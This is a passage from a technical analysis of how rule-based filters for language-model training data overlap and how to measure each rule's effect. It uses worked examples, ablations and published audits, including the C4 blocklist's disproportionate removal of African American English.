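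Comparing the bundle's pass rate of 52% with the product of its two rules' pass rates, 43.2%, recovers the overlap hidden inside the bundle, log(0.520/0.432) = 0.185. The overlap between the bundle and the blocklist adds log(0.420/0.385) = 0.088, which brings the total to the original overlap term of 0.273. About two thirds of the overlap in this example is therefore between the two style rules. An analyst who publishes a result for bundles should list the rules in each one, since a different grouping would give a different product.

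Another solution is to list the most common patterns and group the rest by how many rules fire. For twelve rules, a table of the number of firings has only 13 rows. For the three-rule example, the observed shares and those expected under independence are:

| Number of rules that fire | Informal, observed | Informal, if independent | Formal, observed | Formal, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
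| 0 | 42.0% | 32.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 20.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

In both groups, texts that trip no rules and texts that trip all three are more common than independence predicts, while texts that trip exactly one are rarer. Firings are therefore concentrated in fewer texts than they would be if the rules were independent, but the table doesn't show which rules are responsible for this.

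A log-linear model can estimate the frequency of patterns that are too rare to count reliably. In its pairwise version, the logarithm of a pattern's expected count is a constant plus one term for each rule that fires and one for each pair of rules that fire together. Twelve rules need 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 terms, far fewer than the 4,096 possible patterns. If every pair term is zero, the rules are independent, and the model's survival estimate equals the own-rate product.

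The pairwise model reproduces every rule's firing rate and every pair's overlap, but it assumes no additional effects among three or more rules. An analyst can test this by comparing the model's forecast of survivors with the actual number. For the informal texts, the model forecasts 42.1% survival, almost exactly the true 42.0%. It does badly on the earlier set of 1,000 posts, in which three rules all fired on 100 posts and each fired alone on another 200. It forecasts 36.3% survival for that set, which is further from the true 30% than the own-rate product's 34.3%.

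Empty patterns can prevent the model from producing finite estimates, a problem that *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) analyses in general. If two rules never fire on the same text in the sample, the best estimate of their pair term is minus infinity. Researchers who estimate the number of victims of modern slavery from overlapping lists often have such data, and *Bootstrapping multiple systems estimates to account for model selection* (2023) describes a solution. For each pair of lists, the researcher counts all cases that appear on both, including those that also appear on other lists. If the count is zero, the researcher sets that pair's term to minus infinity, removes every pattern that contains the pair, and fits the remaining terms as usual.

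Those researchers have a harder problem because they have to estimate how many people are on no list. In a filter audit, the equivalent group is the text that survives every rule, which the analyst can count. The analyst therefore doesn't need the model to estimate joint survival, provided the sample is drawn from the text before filtering.

Checking pairs of rules doesn't catch every failure. With three rules, the estimates can fail if every text trips one or two of them, even though every pair overlaps somewhere. *Fitting log-linear models in sparse contingency tables using the eMLEloglin R package* (2016) describes a package that finds the empty patterns causing the failure, so the analyst can remove them and fit the rest.

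Choosing between models is also harder with sparse data. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) simulated three independent lists covering a population of 1,000. When the lists included 1%, 4% and 20% of people, the standard theory behind likelihood-ratio tests fitted poorly, so the paper concludes that neither those tests nor information criteria are reliable for sparse data. Filter rules can easily fire at rates that low. An analyst can instead fit each candidate model to half of the websites and compare how well the models predict the patterns in the other half.

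## Removing one rule at a time

Joint survival measures how much of a group's text a filter stack removes, but not how much each rule contributes. Leave-one-rule-out ablation measures each rule's contribution by switching off that rule, keeping the others on and counting the survivors again. The texts that return are the rule's sole-rule removals, meaning texts that no other rule flags. If every rule tests the whole, unedited text, an analyst can count these removals from the joint survival table without running the filters again.

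### Dropping rules from the three-rule stack

In the earlier table, 420 of 1,000 informal texts survive a punctuation rule (A), a stop-word rule (B) and a blocklist (C). Of the texts removed, 140 fail only A, 60 fail only B and 100 fail only C. Dropping A therefore raises survival from 42% to 56%, dropping B raises it to 48%, and dropping C raises it to 52%.

These gains add up to 300 texts, but the stack removes 580. The other 280 each fail two or more rules, so they return only when the analyst drops every rule they fail.

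| Rules dropped | Survivors | Texts recovered | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 140 | 140 |
| B | 480 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 520 | 100 | 100 |
| A and B | 740 | 320 | 200 |
| A and C | 720 | 300 | 240 |
| B and C | 600 | 180 | 160 |
| All three | 1,000 | 580 | 300 |

Dropping rules A and B together recovers 320 texts, while their separate gains add up to only 200. The other 120 are texts that both A and B remove but no other rule does. Adding up separate gains can therefore understate what dropping several rules would recover, but can never overstate it.

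Changing one rule recovers a smaller share of the removed informal texts than of the removed formal ones. Of the 900 formal texts that the stack removes, 720 (80%) fail only one rule, compared with 52% of the removed informal texts. Dropping the punctuation rule would recover 40% of the removed formal texts and 24% of the removed informal ones.

Multiplying pass rates predicts these gains poorly. For informal texts, the own-rate product is 32.0% with all three rules, 53.3% without A, 44.4% without B and 43.2% without C. The predicted gains are 21.3, 12.4 and 11.2 percentage points, but the actual gains are 14, 6 and 10. The product ranks B above C because B rejects more texts, but 220 of the 280 texts B rejects also fail another rule, so removing B would not keep them in.

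Ranking rules by their sole-rule removals can require a large sample. Among 1,000 informal texts, C's lead over B is 40 texts, with a 95% margin of error of about 25. Among 100 texts with the same proportions, the lead would be 4 and the margin about 8, so the analyst couldn't tell which rule mattered more.

### Four measures of a rule's effect

Sole-rule removals are one of four common ways to measure what a rule does. The table applies all four to the informal texts.

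| Measure | A | B | C | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firings, each rule alone | 400 | 280 | 260 | 940 | How many texts would this rule remove if it were the only one? |
| Sole-rule removals | 140 | 60 | 100 | 300 | How many texts would return if only this rule were dropped? |
| Removals in the order A, B, C | 400 | 80 | 100 | 580 | How many texts does this rule remove after the earlier ones have run? |
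| Equal shares, rounded | 257 | 157 | 167 | 580 | How much of the total removal belongs to this rule if all the rules that fire on a text share it equally? |

Firings add up to more than the 580 removed texts because a text counts once for every rule that fires on it. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a multilingual training set, gives the share of documents that each filter discards independently and the share that all the filters remove together. Readers can't calculate from those shares how many more documents would be kept if one filter were removed.

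### How order changes the result

The blocklist removes 260 informal texts if it runs first and 100 if it runs last. If it runs second, it removes 120 after the punctuation rule or 160 after the stop-word rule. The same 420 texts survive whatever the order.

Published figures for English filters show how much a filter's removal rate might depend on when it runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied an English filter directly to a sample of Common Crawl, and 28.2% of the tokens remained. Ettinger and colleagues ran the Olmo 3 English filter late because it was the slowest, and it removed only 2.44% of the original documents, or about 11% of those that reached it. The studies used different pools of text, and the first counted tokens while the second counted documents, so order may explain only part of the difference. But a reader who took 2.44%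 as the filter's firing rate would probably conclude, wrongly, that the crawl was almost entirely English.

Removal in sequence helps a developer decide which rule to add next. The company Reflection chose rules for its language model Beam this way, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A judge model scored sample documents from 0 to 4. The developers calculated each candidate rule's efficiency by dividing the rise in the average score by the share of tokens removed. A rule that removed 10% of the tokens and raised the average from 2.0 to 2.1 would have an efficiency of 1. After inspecting what the leading candidates would remove, the developers applied one rule and tested the rest on the surviving documents.

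A rule chosen early in such a process can become nearly redundant. If a developer started with the stop-word rule from the example, it would remove 280 informal texts, but dropping it after the other two rules were added would recover only 60. The developer could find this by ablating the finished stack, but not from the efficiency figures for each step.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a disease has several risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and occupational dust together for 51.2%. Dust receives the remaining 10.0% if smoking is counted first, but its share could be larger if dust is counted first. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests that such sequential figures may be useful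 when health programmes will address the risk factors one after another.

Separate effects can add up differently in epidemiology and text filtering. If a case of disease needs two causes, removing either one prevents it, so the case counts towards both causes and their percentages can add up to more than 100%. If a text trips two rules, it returns only if the developer drops both, so it doesn't count as a sole-rule removal for either.

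### Sharing each removed text equally

Averaging over every possible order removes the effect of order. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* describes this average for health risks. Game theorists call the same kind of average the Shapley value, after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley. Let n be the number of rules, S a set of rules that have already run, and v(S) the number of texts that those rules remove. With the formula as the *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) paper states it for players in a game,

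Shapley value of rule i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain rule i, and |S| is the number of rules in S. The second bracket is the number of texts that rule i removes after S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the rules in S come before it.

Three rules can be applied in six orders. The blocklist comes first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other rules. Its Shapley value is (2 × 260 + 120 + 160 + 2 × 100)/6 = 166.7 texts.

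A quicker method gives the same answer. For each removed text, divide one unit of credit equally among the rules that fire on it. The blocklist gets full credit for 100 texts, half for the 60 it shares with A and the 20 it shares with B, and a third for the 80 that trip all three:

100 + 60/2 + 20/2 + 80/3 = 166.7.

*MaxShapley* (2025), which presents a method for dividing credit among the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, proves a general version of this result. For filter rules, the proof starts with a single text. Whatever order the rules run in, the first one to fire on the text removes it. If h rules fire on the text, each is equally likely to come first in a random order, so each receives 1/h of the credit on average. Adding up a rule's shares over all the texts gives its Shapley value. This takes one pass through the verdict matrix, even though twelve rules have 479,001,600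 orders.

The equal shares are convenient for reporting because they add up to the total number of texts removed, but they don't predict the effect of changing a rule. Dropping the punctuation rule, for example, recovers only 140 texts, although its share is 257.

Duplicate rules affect both measures. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of the punctuation rule. The stack removes the same texts as before, but neither copy has any sole-rule removals, because the other rejects the same texts. The punctuation rule's equal share rises from 257 texts to 300 across the two copies, while the stop-word rule's share falls from 157 to 130.

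Real stacks contain near-duplicate rules, such as the two stop-word tests in the FLUX pipeline. An analyst should also drop such rules together, because dropping them one at a time may make each look harmless even when the pair removes a lot of text.

### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues ran a leave-one-rule-out ablation by comparing C4 with a version that used every C4 rule except the blocklist. Adding the blocklist cut the number of documents by 7.6%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. These figures imply that the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

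The removal rate varied widely between dialect categories:

| Dialect category | Documents the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These rates apply only to documents that passed every other C4 rule. In the three-rule example, 520 informal texts pass the other two rules, and the blocklist removes 100 of them. The same calculation therefore gives 19.2%, but the blocklist fires on 26% of all informal texts. Its firing rate on AAE in the original crawl could likewise be higher or lower than 42%.

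The 42% figure also doesn't show how much AAE text survives the whole stack. If the other C4 rules kept 30% of AAE documents, the blocklist would reduce survival to 17.4%, a loss of 12.6 percentage points. If they kept 60%, survival would fall to 34.8%, a loss of 25.2 points. The other rules had already cut the corpus from 1.1 billion documents to 395 million, but Dodge and colleagues measured dialects only in the versions with and without the blocklist.

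They also grouped 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. They read a sample of removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

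The blocklist also changed the grammar of the surviving AAE. Deas and colleagues ran CGEdit, which looks for grammatical constructions, on the documents classified as AAE in the versions with and without the blocklist. All 17 constructions were less frequent in the version with the blocklist. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common construction CGEdit found without the blocklist, and it became far less common with it. A count of surviving documents would not show this change.

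### Why a recount found a lower rate

Deas and colleagues recounted the AAE documents and found 447,032 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist therefore removed 166,428 documents, or 37%, compared with the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported. Both teams used the same dialect classifier and counted documents for which AAE was the most likely category.

The published percentages give some clues about the difference. Dodge and colleagues reported that 0.07% of C4's documents were AAE, which is about 255,500. If the blocklist had removed 42% of the AAE documents, about 440,500 would have existed before it ran. That is close to the recount's starting total, although rounding in the 0.07% means the true number could be between about 409,000 and 472,000. The recount differs more in the number of AAE documents left afterwards, which is about 25,000 higher.

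One possible reason is that Deas and colleagues applied the blocklist themselves to identify the documents it would remove. If their program handled punctuation or phrases differently from the original, it could have matched fewer documents. Their list may also have differed slightly from the original.

The two teams may also have classified documents differently. Many of the AAE labels were weak, so small differences in how they split texts into words could have moved documents between categories. Deas and colleagues also describe a wider selection that includes any document with an AAE score above 0.3, even if another category scored higher. Counting these documents could have lowered the removal rate, but would probably have raised the starting total too.

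The earlier figures are also inconsistent. About 98% of C4's documents are White-aligned, so the four dialect rates imply that the blocklist removed about 6.3% of all documents, but the document totals imply 7.6%. Dodge and colleagues may have left some documents out of the dialect analysis, which could have affected the 42% figure.

None of these explanations is certain, but even 37% is about five times the removal rate for all documents. Classifier errors affect both figures, so the rate for genuine AAE could be higher or lower.

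### Ablations that retrain a model

Researchers also use "ablation" for experiments that train models on differently filtered text and compare the results. Retraining and recounting aren't interchangeable, because a recount shows which texts a rule removes, while retraining shows how a change in the training text affects performance on particular tests.

Benchmark scores can stay similar even when the amount of text kept changes a lot. *CuraWeb* (2026) compared a pipeline that used both rules and a model-based filter with one that used only rules. The two performed similarly, but the pipeline that used both kept about twice as much text that its developers considered high-quality.

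The result of retraining can depend on model size. Mohri and colleagues trained models on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. Three versions each used a single filter, a fourth used a full set of heuristic rules, and a fifth added deduplication and a quality classifier to those rules. With a model of only 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text did worse than the first four filtered versions, and the researchers saw no sign that it would catch up. With models of at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually did better than all five.

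This experiment applied one filter at a time to unfiltered text, whereas leave-one-rule-out ablation removes one rule from a complete stack. The two designs can give different results for the same rule. A stop-word rule might help a model trained on raw web pages but add nothing after an English filter.

Some retraining experiments change several things at once. Gowtham and colleagues compared four versions of the FLUX pipeline, and the final version dropped the bad-words filter and added six line-cleaning rules, so any difference in scores between the last two versions combines the effects of both changes. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) both dropped heuristic filters and changed the program that extracts text from HTML, and found only marginal differences in accuracy. The two changes could have partly cancelled each other out.

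The amount of training also affects what a comparison measures. Gowtham and colleagues trained each model on 10.6 billion tokens, regardless of how much text its pipeline had produced. This tests the average usefulness of the surviving text, but not the benefit of having more of it. Mohri and colleagues let models train on each dataset many times and compared the best results, so their comparison could reveal the benefit of a larger dataset.

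To study the effect on AAE, researchers would also need to test the models on AAE. Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text from C4, from a collection of educational web pages and from a set of synthetic texts. C4's blocklist had already removed much of that dataset's AAE, and the other two sources were also unlikely to show whether a model had improved at predicting informal dialect.

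Even a test on AAE wouldn't show why a model had improved. Dropping C4's blocklist restores about 30 million documents, and the 166,428 AAE documents in the recount make up about 0.6% of them. A model trained on all 30 million might handle AAE better because it had seen more AAE, or because it had seen more swearing and informal writing in other varieties of English. Researchers could separate these effects by training another model on C4 plus only the restored AAE documents.

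Scoring the removed text with existing models takes less compute. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese web pages, compared documents removed at each filtering stage with 10,000 documents from the final collection. Documents removed by the Gopher quality rules were harder for language models to predict than the final text, which the paper treats as confirmation that they were of low quality. But repetitive documents were easy to predict, so predictability is not a reliable measure of quality.

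The method is especially risky for dialects. A model that has seen little African American English (AAE) will probably predict it poorly even when it is well written, so a high difficulty score could mean either poor text or an unfamiliar dialect. The samples also depend on the order of the filters. To help developers decide whether to drop a rule, native speakers could read a sample of the texts that only that rule removes, since those are the texts that would return.

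## Checking the independence assumption against published filter audits

The worked examples used invented counts, so they show how multiplying pass rates can go wrong but not whether it does on real web pages. A test on real pages needs each rule's pass rate and a direct count of the pages that pass every rule, both from the same set of pages. Step-by-step counts, like those Ettinger and colleagues gave for Olmo 3, can't test the assumption because multiplying the pass rates from each step always reproduces the overall pass rate. The best published data come from AboutMe, for which Lucy and colleagues applied the Gopher rules to one page from each of 10.3 million websites.

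### Eight groups of Gopher rules

Lucy and colleagues reported how often each rule fired, counting all the repetition limits as one group:

| Rule group | Pages on which it fires |
|---|---|
| Length | 20.1% |
| Repetition | 13.4% |
| Stop words | 9.7% |
| Alphabetic words | 3.5% |
| Ellipses | 1.1% |
| Word length | 0.9% |
| Symbols | 0.1% |
| Bullets | 0.04% |

Multiplying the eight pass rates gives a forecast of 58.9% survival, or 41.1% removal. Lucy and colleagues did not report this product or the ones below, which are new calculations from the published rates.

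The eight groups together reportedly removed 25.9% of pages from individuals' websites and 28.3% of pages from organisations' websites. Every website in the data belongs to one class or the other, so weighting these rates by the 2.6 million individuals and 7.7 million organisations gives an overall removal rate of 27.7%. Multiplying the pass rates therefore overstates removal by 13 percentage points, almost half of the actual rate.

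The firing rates add up to 49.0%, so each removed page failed an average of 49.0/27.7 = 1.8 rule groups. If the groups were independent, the average would be 49.0/41.1 = 1.2. Independence also predicts that 34% of all pages would fail exactly one group. The true share can't be more than about 20%, because if it were, there would be too few other removed pages to account for the remaining firings.

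Much of this overlap probably comes from very short pages. An eight-word page fails the 50-word minimum and may well contain fewer than two of the listed stop words. If the program counts phrases that occur only once, the page can also fail a repetition limit without repeating anything, because any two-word phrase makes up about a quarter of its characters and the limit for the most common phrase is 20%.

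The error would probably be larger if each repetition limit had its own rate, because a page full of duplicate lines tends to exceed several limits at once. The combined rate of 13.4% already accounts for that overlap.

However, the sample isn't a random draw from the crawl. It covers only English pages from websites with an "about" page, and it includes just one page per website, even for a forum with a million pages. The rules might overlap more on the original crawl than they do in this sample, or less.

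### The same test by topic

Lucy and colleagues sorted the websites into 50 topics by the vocabulary of their "about" pages. For the ten topics that lost the most pages and the ten that lost the fewest, they listed the total removal rate and the three rule groups that fired most often. In all 20 topics, those groups were length, repetition and stop words. The table shows nine of the 20 topics, each with a forecast made by multiplying the pass rates of the three groups.

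| Topic | Length fires | Repetition fires | Stop words fires | Forecast removal, three groups | Actual removal, all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 33% | 25% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| Furniture and jewellery | 32% | 23% | 16% | 56% | 42% |
| Online shops | 26% | 24% | 17% | 53% | 40% |
| Photography | 29% | 16% | 14% | 49% | 35% |
| Food and restaurants | 24% | 14% | 11% | 42% | 32% |
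| Travel | 15% | 10% | 7% | 29% | 22% |
| Writing and books | 16% | 10% | 6% | 29% | 21% |
| Blogs | 13% | 8% | 6% | 25% | 19% |
| Law | 13% | 9% | 5% | 25% | 19% |

In all 20 topics, the removal rate forecast from three rule groups is higher than the actual rate for all eight. The difference ranges from about 6 points for law and blogs to 14 for furniture and jewellery. Including the other five groups could only raise the forecasts. Rounding can't reverse the result either. For law, the most favourable rounding still gives a forecast of 23.5%, against an actual rate of 19.5%.

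An analyst with only corpus-wide rates would forecast 41% removal for every topic. As the earlier arithmetic would suggest, this is too low for fashion and far too high for law. It is also too high for most topics that fail the rules more often than average. Only fashion and furniture lose more than 41% of their pages, so the pooled-rate product overstates removal for the other 48 topics. It also overstates removal for all 15 world regions that Lucy and colleagues compared, which lost between 26% and 31%. Among the 780 occupations and other social roles they studied, only jewellery designers lost more than the forecast, at 42%.

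Even for fashion, the topic that loses the most, overlap offsets at least 70% of the effect of lower pass rates. The overlap term is at least 0.28 and the rate term is −0.38 or lower, and the two sum to −0.11.

The pooled-rate product for these eight groups would understate the removal of African American English (AAE) only if they removed more than 41% of it, about 1.5 times the average rate. No one seems to have published their removal rate for AAE. Adding a blocklist would make understatement much more likely. A blocklist that fires on 7.6% of pages would raise the pooled forecast to 45.5%. Suppose it removed 37% of the AAE pages that passed the Gopher rules, matching the lower of the two estimates for C4's blocklist after C4's other rules. The forecast would then be too low if the Gopher rules removed more than 14% of AAE pages. Those rules removed at least 16% of the pages for every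 social role and at least 19% for every topic, so the forecast would probably understate the removal of AAE, unless errors in the dialect labels have greatly inflated the blocklist figure.

### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages survived more often than organisations' pages under the Gopher rules and the other nine filters they tested. They had expected the reverse, because earlier research suggested that filters might penalise colloquial language, and organisations can afford professional editors.

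Part of the reason is that organisations run most of the websites in heavily filtered topics, such as online shops. But organisations also lost more pages than individuals within the same topic, under every filter but one. Their pages were shorter and more repetitive, and had more "words" without letters and fewer of Gopher's stop words.

A page by an individual isn't necessarily informal, though. The social roles with the lowest removal rates included counsellors, hypnotherapists and executive coaches, whose websites may be carefully edited. The blog topic is better evidence that personal writing can pass the filters, since it tied with law for the lowest removal rate. But the post about the missed bus is much shorter than a typical blog entry and would probably appear on a social network, not on a personal website with an "about" page.

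### Filters that look for different faults

The Gopher rules overlap partly because several of them respond to short text. Filters that look for unrelated faults may reject different pages. AboutMe can't show whether they do, because Lucy and colleagues studied the ten filters "in isolation".

One of the other filters was a classifier that scores pages by their similarity to pages that Wikipedia cites. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, they removed 21% of the blog pages. The Gopher rules removed 19% of the blog pages. A pipeline that used both filters could remove from 21% to 40% of the blog pages, depending on how much their removals overlapped. Multiplying the pass rates gives 36%.

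Lucy and colleagues also compared four language identifiers' average scores for each topic and found a mean rank correlation of 0.87, so the same topics tended to get low scores from all four. Topic averages don't show whether the identifiers gave low scores to the same pages within a topic, so the correlation gives information about the rate term but not the overlap term.

Soldaini and colleagues compared filters document by document for Dolma. Most of the correlations were low, although a low correlation is weak evidence about overlap when one filter flags far fewer documents than the other. One correlation was negative, between the Gopher rules and deduplication, which tended to flag different documents, especially among pages with little resemblance to Wikipedia. For example, the Gopher rules flag random strings of characters, which seldom have duplicates. The filters for personal information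 and hate speech were positively correlated, probably because hate speech is often aimed at particular people.

Soldaini and colleagues found that small models did better on benchmarks with a strict threshold for toxic content, which removed 29% to 35% of the data, than with a lenient one, which removed 5.5% to 7.3%. They still chose the lenient threshold because quality filters, content filters and deduplication removed such different text that the strict one would have left too little. They called this a "compounded filtering effect".

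When filters remove small shares of a corpus, independence predicts low overlap, so finding low overlap doesn't mean that multiplying pass rates would have understated the loss by much. For example, two filters that remove 15% and 7% of a corpus remove 21% together if they are independent and 22% if they never overlap.

Soldaini and colleagues also report a result close to independence. They divided the web text into three parts by its similarity to Wikipedia and found that the hand-written rules left the proportions of the three parts unchanged. If the rules remove the same share of each part, multiplying pass rates gives the right answer for a pipeline that applies the rules and also drops the least similar part. This finding is hard to reconcile with their remark that the Gopher rules remove many documents unlike Wikipedia, unless those documents are too short to change the proportions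 much.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) provides a clearer case of filters that reject different text. It tests a quality classifier that favours pages resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The classifier removed 45% of all sentences, but only 31% of the sentences that various harm filters flagged. A similar classifier based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences and less than 10% of the flagged ones.

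Multiplying the pass rates would therefore slightly understate how much text the quality and harm filters remove together. If the harm filters flagged 4% of sentences, the expected overlap with the OpenWebText classifier's removals would be 1.8% of all sentences under independence. The actual overlap would be 1.2%, so multiplication would understate the combined removal by 0.6 percentage points. For the Gopher rules, multiplication overstates the combined removal by 13 points.

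### Why corpus-wide correlations don't settle the matter for a group

A small group has little effect on a correlation measured across a whole corpus. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of a corpus. Two rules each fire on 40% of the subgroup and on 10% of the other texts, where they are independent. The table compares three possible relationships between the rules within the subgroup:

| Relationship within the subgroup | Correlation (phi) in the whole corpus | Subgroup's joint survival |
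|---|---|---|
| The rules fire on the same texts | 0.04 | 60% |
| The rules are independent | 0.01 | 36% |
| The rules never fire on the same text | −0.01 | 20% |

The subgroup's survival rate can be three times as high in one case as in another, even though an analyst would call all three correlations negligible. A sample of 20 million documents is large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.04 from one of 0.01, but a slight correlation among the other 99% of texts could produce the same difference.

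Dolma provides some evidence that overlap between filters varies with the kind of text. Soldaini and colleagues calculated separate correlations for three parts of the web text, and the negative correlation between the Gopher rules and deduplication was strongest in the part least like Wikipedia. That part holds about half of the text and mixes informal writing with random strings and lists, so its correlation can't be used as an estimate for a dialect.

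### Tests by dialect

Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on two equal-sized sets of web texts from RedPajama-V2. The Twitter-based dialect classifier had scored the texts in one set at 0.8 or more for AAE. The texts in the other set met the same threshold for White Mainstream English, which Deas and colleagues associate with white Americans and with sources such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE texts lower average scores, so those filters were more likely to remove AAE texts. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

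Dialect may not explain the whole difference. The AAE texts were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages got higher scores from all but one of their model-based filters. The labels are also doubtful, since annotators found AAE features in only about 30% of the C4 texts with AAE scores this high. Some of the low filter scores may come from mislabelled lists of names and search terms.

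Average scores also don't determine removal rates. Suppose every text in group A scores 0.4, while half the texts in group B score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Group A has the lower average, 0.4 against 0.5. But a filter that removes texts scoring below 0.2 would remove half of group B and none of group A.

Deas and colleagues compared average scores one filter at a time, so the results don't show whether the 13 filters give low scores to the same AAE texts. If a pipeline used three of them and each removed 10% of AAE texts, between 70% and 90% would survive, depending on how much the removals overlapped. Also, most of the 16 filters are trained models, so the test provides little evidence about hand-written rules.

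Soldaini and colleagues tested Dolma's toxicity filter on Reddit comments from forums devoted to particular countries or places. The share of comments flagged differed by less than 5% between any two locations at every threshold they chose, which they took as a sign of little or no bias. If they meant percentage points, this standard is loose, because a filter that flags 4% of one group's comments and 8% of another's would meet it. They compared national and regional varieties of English and did not separate AAE from other American English.

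### Tests by the people a text mentions

Other audits define groups by the people a text mentions instead of by how it is written. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocked websites. They found that recent reports tended to describe these methods vaguely and developers rarely released their filtering code. They also found few attempts to limit the effect on groups that face discrimination, and named Dolma's toxicity test as an exception.

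The researchers then applied each of seven filters separately to English text from Common Crawl that named people listed in Wikidata. The table shows the number of mentions that two of the filters removed. They used "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for some minorities in Western countries, including African Americans.

| People mentioned | C4 blocklist | OpenWebText classifier |
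|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 44.6% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% | 42.6% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% | 33.4% |

The two filters affect men and women in opposite ways, but the limits on joint removal are enough to show that a pipeline using both would remove a larger share of mentions of Western men than of Western women. Mentions of Western women would fall by at most 4.2 + 33.1 = 37.3%, while mentions of Western men would fall by at least 44.6%.

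Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured overlap between three toxicity classifiers, but for all groups combined. One of them, profanity-check, flagged less than 1% of the mentions in every group. It flagged 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier had flagged, far more than independence would predict. This overlap hardly changes joint survival, because each classifier removes so little text.

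The later study *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen an AI system's prompts and replies. It measured agreement between each pair of systems on all sentences together, and flag rates separately by the gender and region of the people mentioned. C4's blocklist, for example, matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

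Stranisci and colleagues calculated these firing rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. This selection makes filters look as if they reject different text. Suppose two independent filters each flag 10% of all sentences. At least one filter flags 19%, and both flag 1%. Among the flagged sentences, each filter has a rate of 10/19 = 53%, so an analyst who multiplied the rates would expect both to flag 28%. They actually both flag 1/19 = 5%, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the filters are negatively correlated.

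The sample had already passed a language identifier and a minimum-length filter based on C4's rules, so the study can't show how those filters overlap with the blocklist.

### Joint removal by group

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives joint removal rates for three collections of web pages, covering science and engineering, computer code, and mathematics. A full set of Gopher-style filters would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens in each collection, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. Without each rule's pass rate in those collections, a reader can't tell whether multiplying the pass rates would have predicted these losses.

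No published audit seems to give the same figure for a dialect. The table shows which of the necessary measurements each source provides for its groups.

| Source | Groups | Rate for each filter | Joint removal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy and colleagues | Topics, roles, regions | Top three rule groups, for 20 topics | Yes, for Gopher rules | No |
| Soldaini and colleagues | Similarity to Wikipedia | No | No | Pairwise correlations |
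| Deas and colleagues | AAE and White Mainstream English | Average scores only | No | No |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | People mentioned | Yes | No | No |
| Stranisci and colleagues | People mentioned | Only among flagged sentences | No | No |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Three technical subjects | No | Yes | No |

Deas and colleagues came closest to having the data needed to test independence for a dialect, because they ran all 16 filters on the same labelled texts. An analyst could use each text's 16 scores to set a threshold for every filter and count the texts that pass them all. Once native speakers had checked the dialect labels, the analyst could then run the Gopher and C4 rules on the same texts to measure how many survive a stack of hand-written rules.

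## Changing the rules in response to the results

A developer who finds that a stack removes too much of a group's text can drop a rule, loosen its threshold, remove a text only when two rules fire, replace the separate vetoes with a score, or restore good texts after someone has read them. The three-rule example, with its punctuation rule (A), stop-word rule (B) and blocklist (C), shows how these options differ.

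### Removal rates under each remedy

Dropping rule A cuts removal from 58% to 44% for informal texts and from 10% to 6% for formal ones. Loosening A returns only the texts that came close to passing. If 80 of the 140 informal texts that fail only A and 120 of the 360 such formal texts passed a looser threshold, removal would fall to 50% for informal texts and 8.7% for formal ones.

Removing a text only when it fails at least two rules restores every text that failed just one, so informal removal falls to 28% and formal removal to 2%. The gap between the groups narrows from 48 percentage points to 26, and informal texts' share of the surviving corpus rises from 4.9% to 7.5%. But informal texts are now removed at 14 times the rate of formal ones, up from 5.8 times, because a larger share of the removed formal texts had failed only one rule.

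In a longer stack, two related rules can fire for the same reason, as the punctuation rule and the sentence minimum did on the missed-bus post. A developer can avoid this double counting by grouping related rules into bundles and requiring two bundles to fire.

A score gives the developer more control. Each rule that fires adds points to a text's score, and the pipeline removes the text when the score reaches a limit. Requiring two firings is the special case where every rule is worth one point and the limit is two. If A is worth two points, it can still remove a text by itself, but B and C can do so only together. The pipeline then removes 42% of informal texts and 6% of formal ones, almost the same as after dropping A.

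### How much of the returned text is usable

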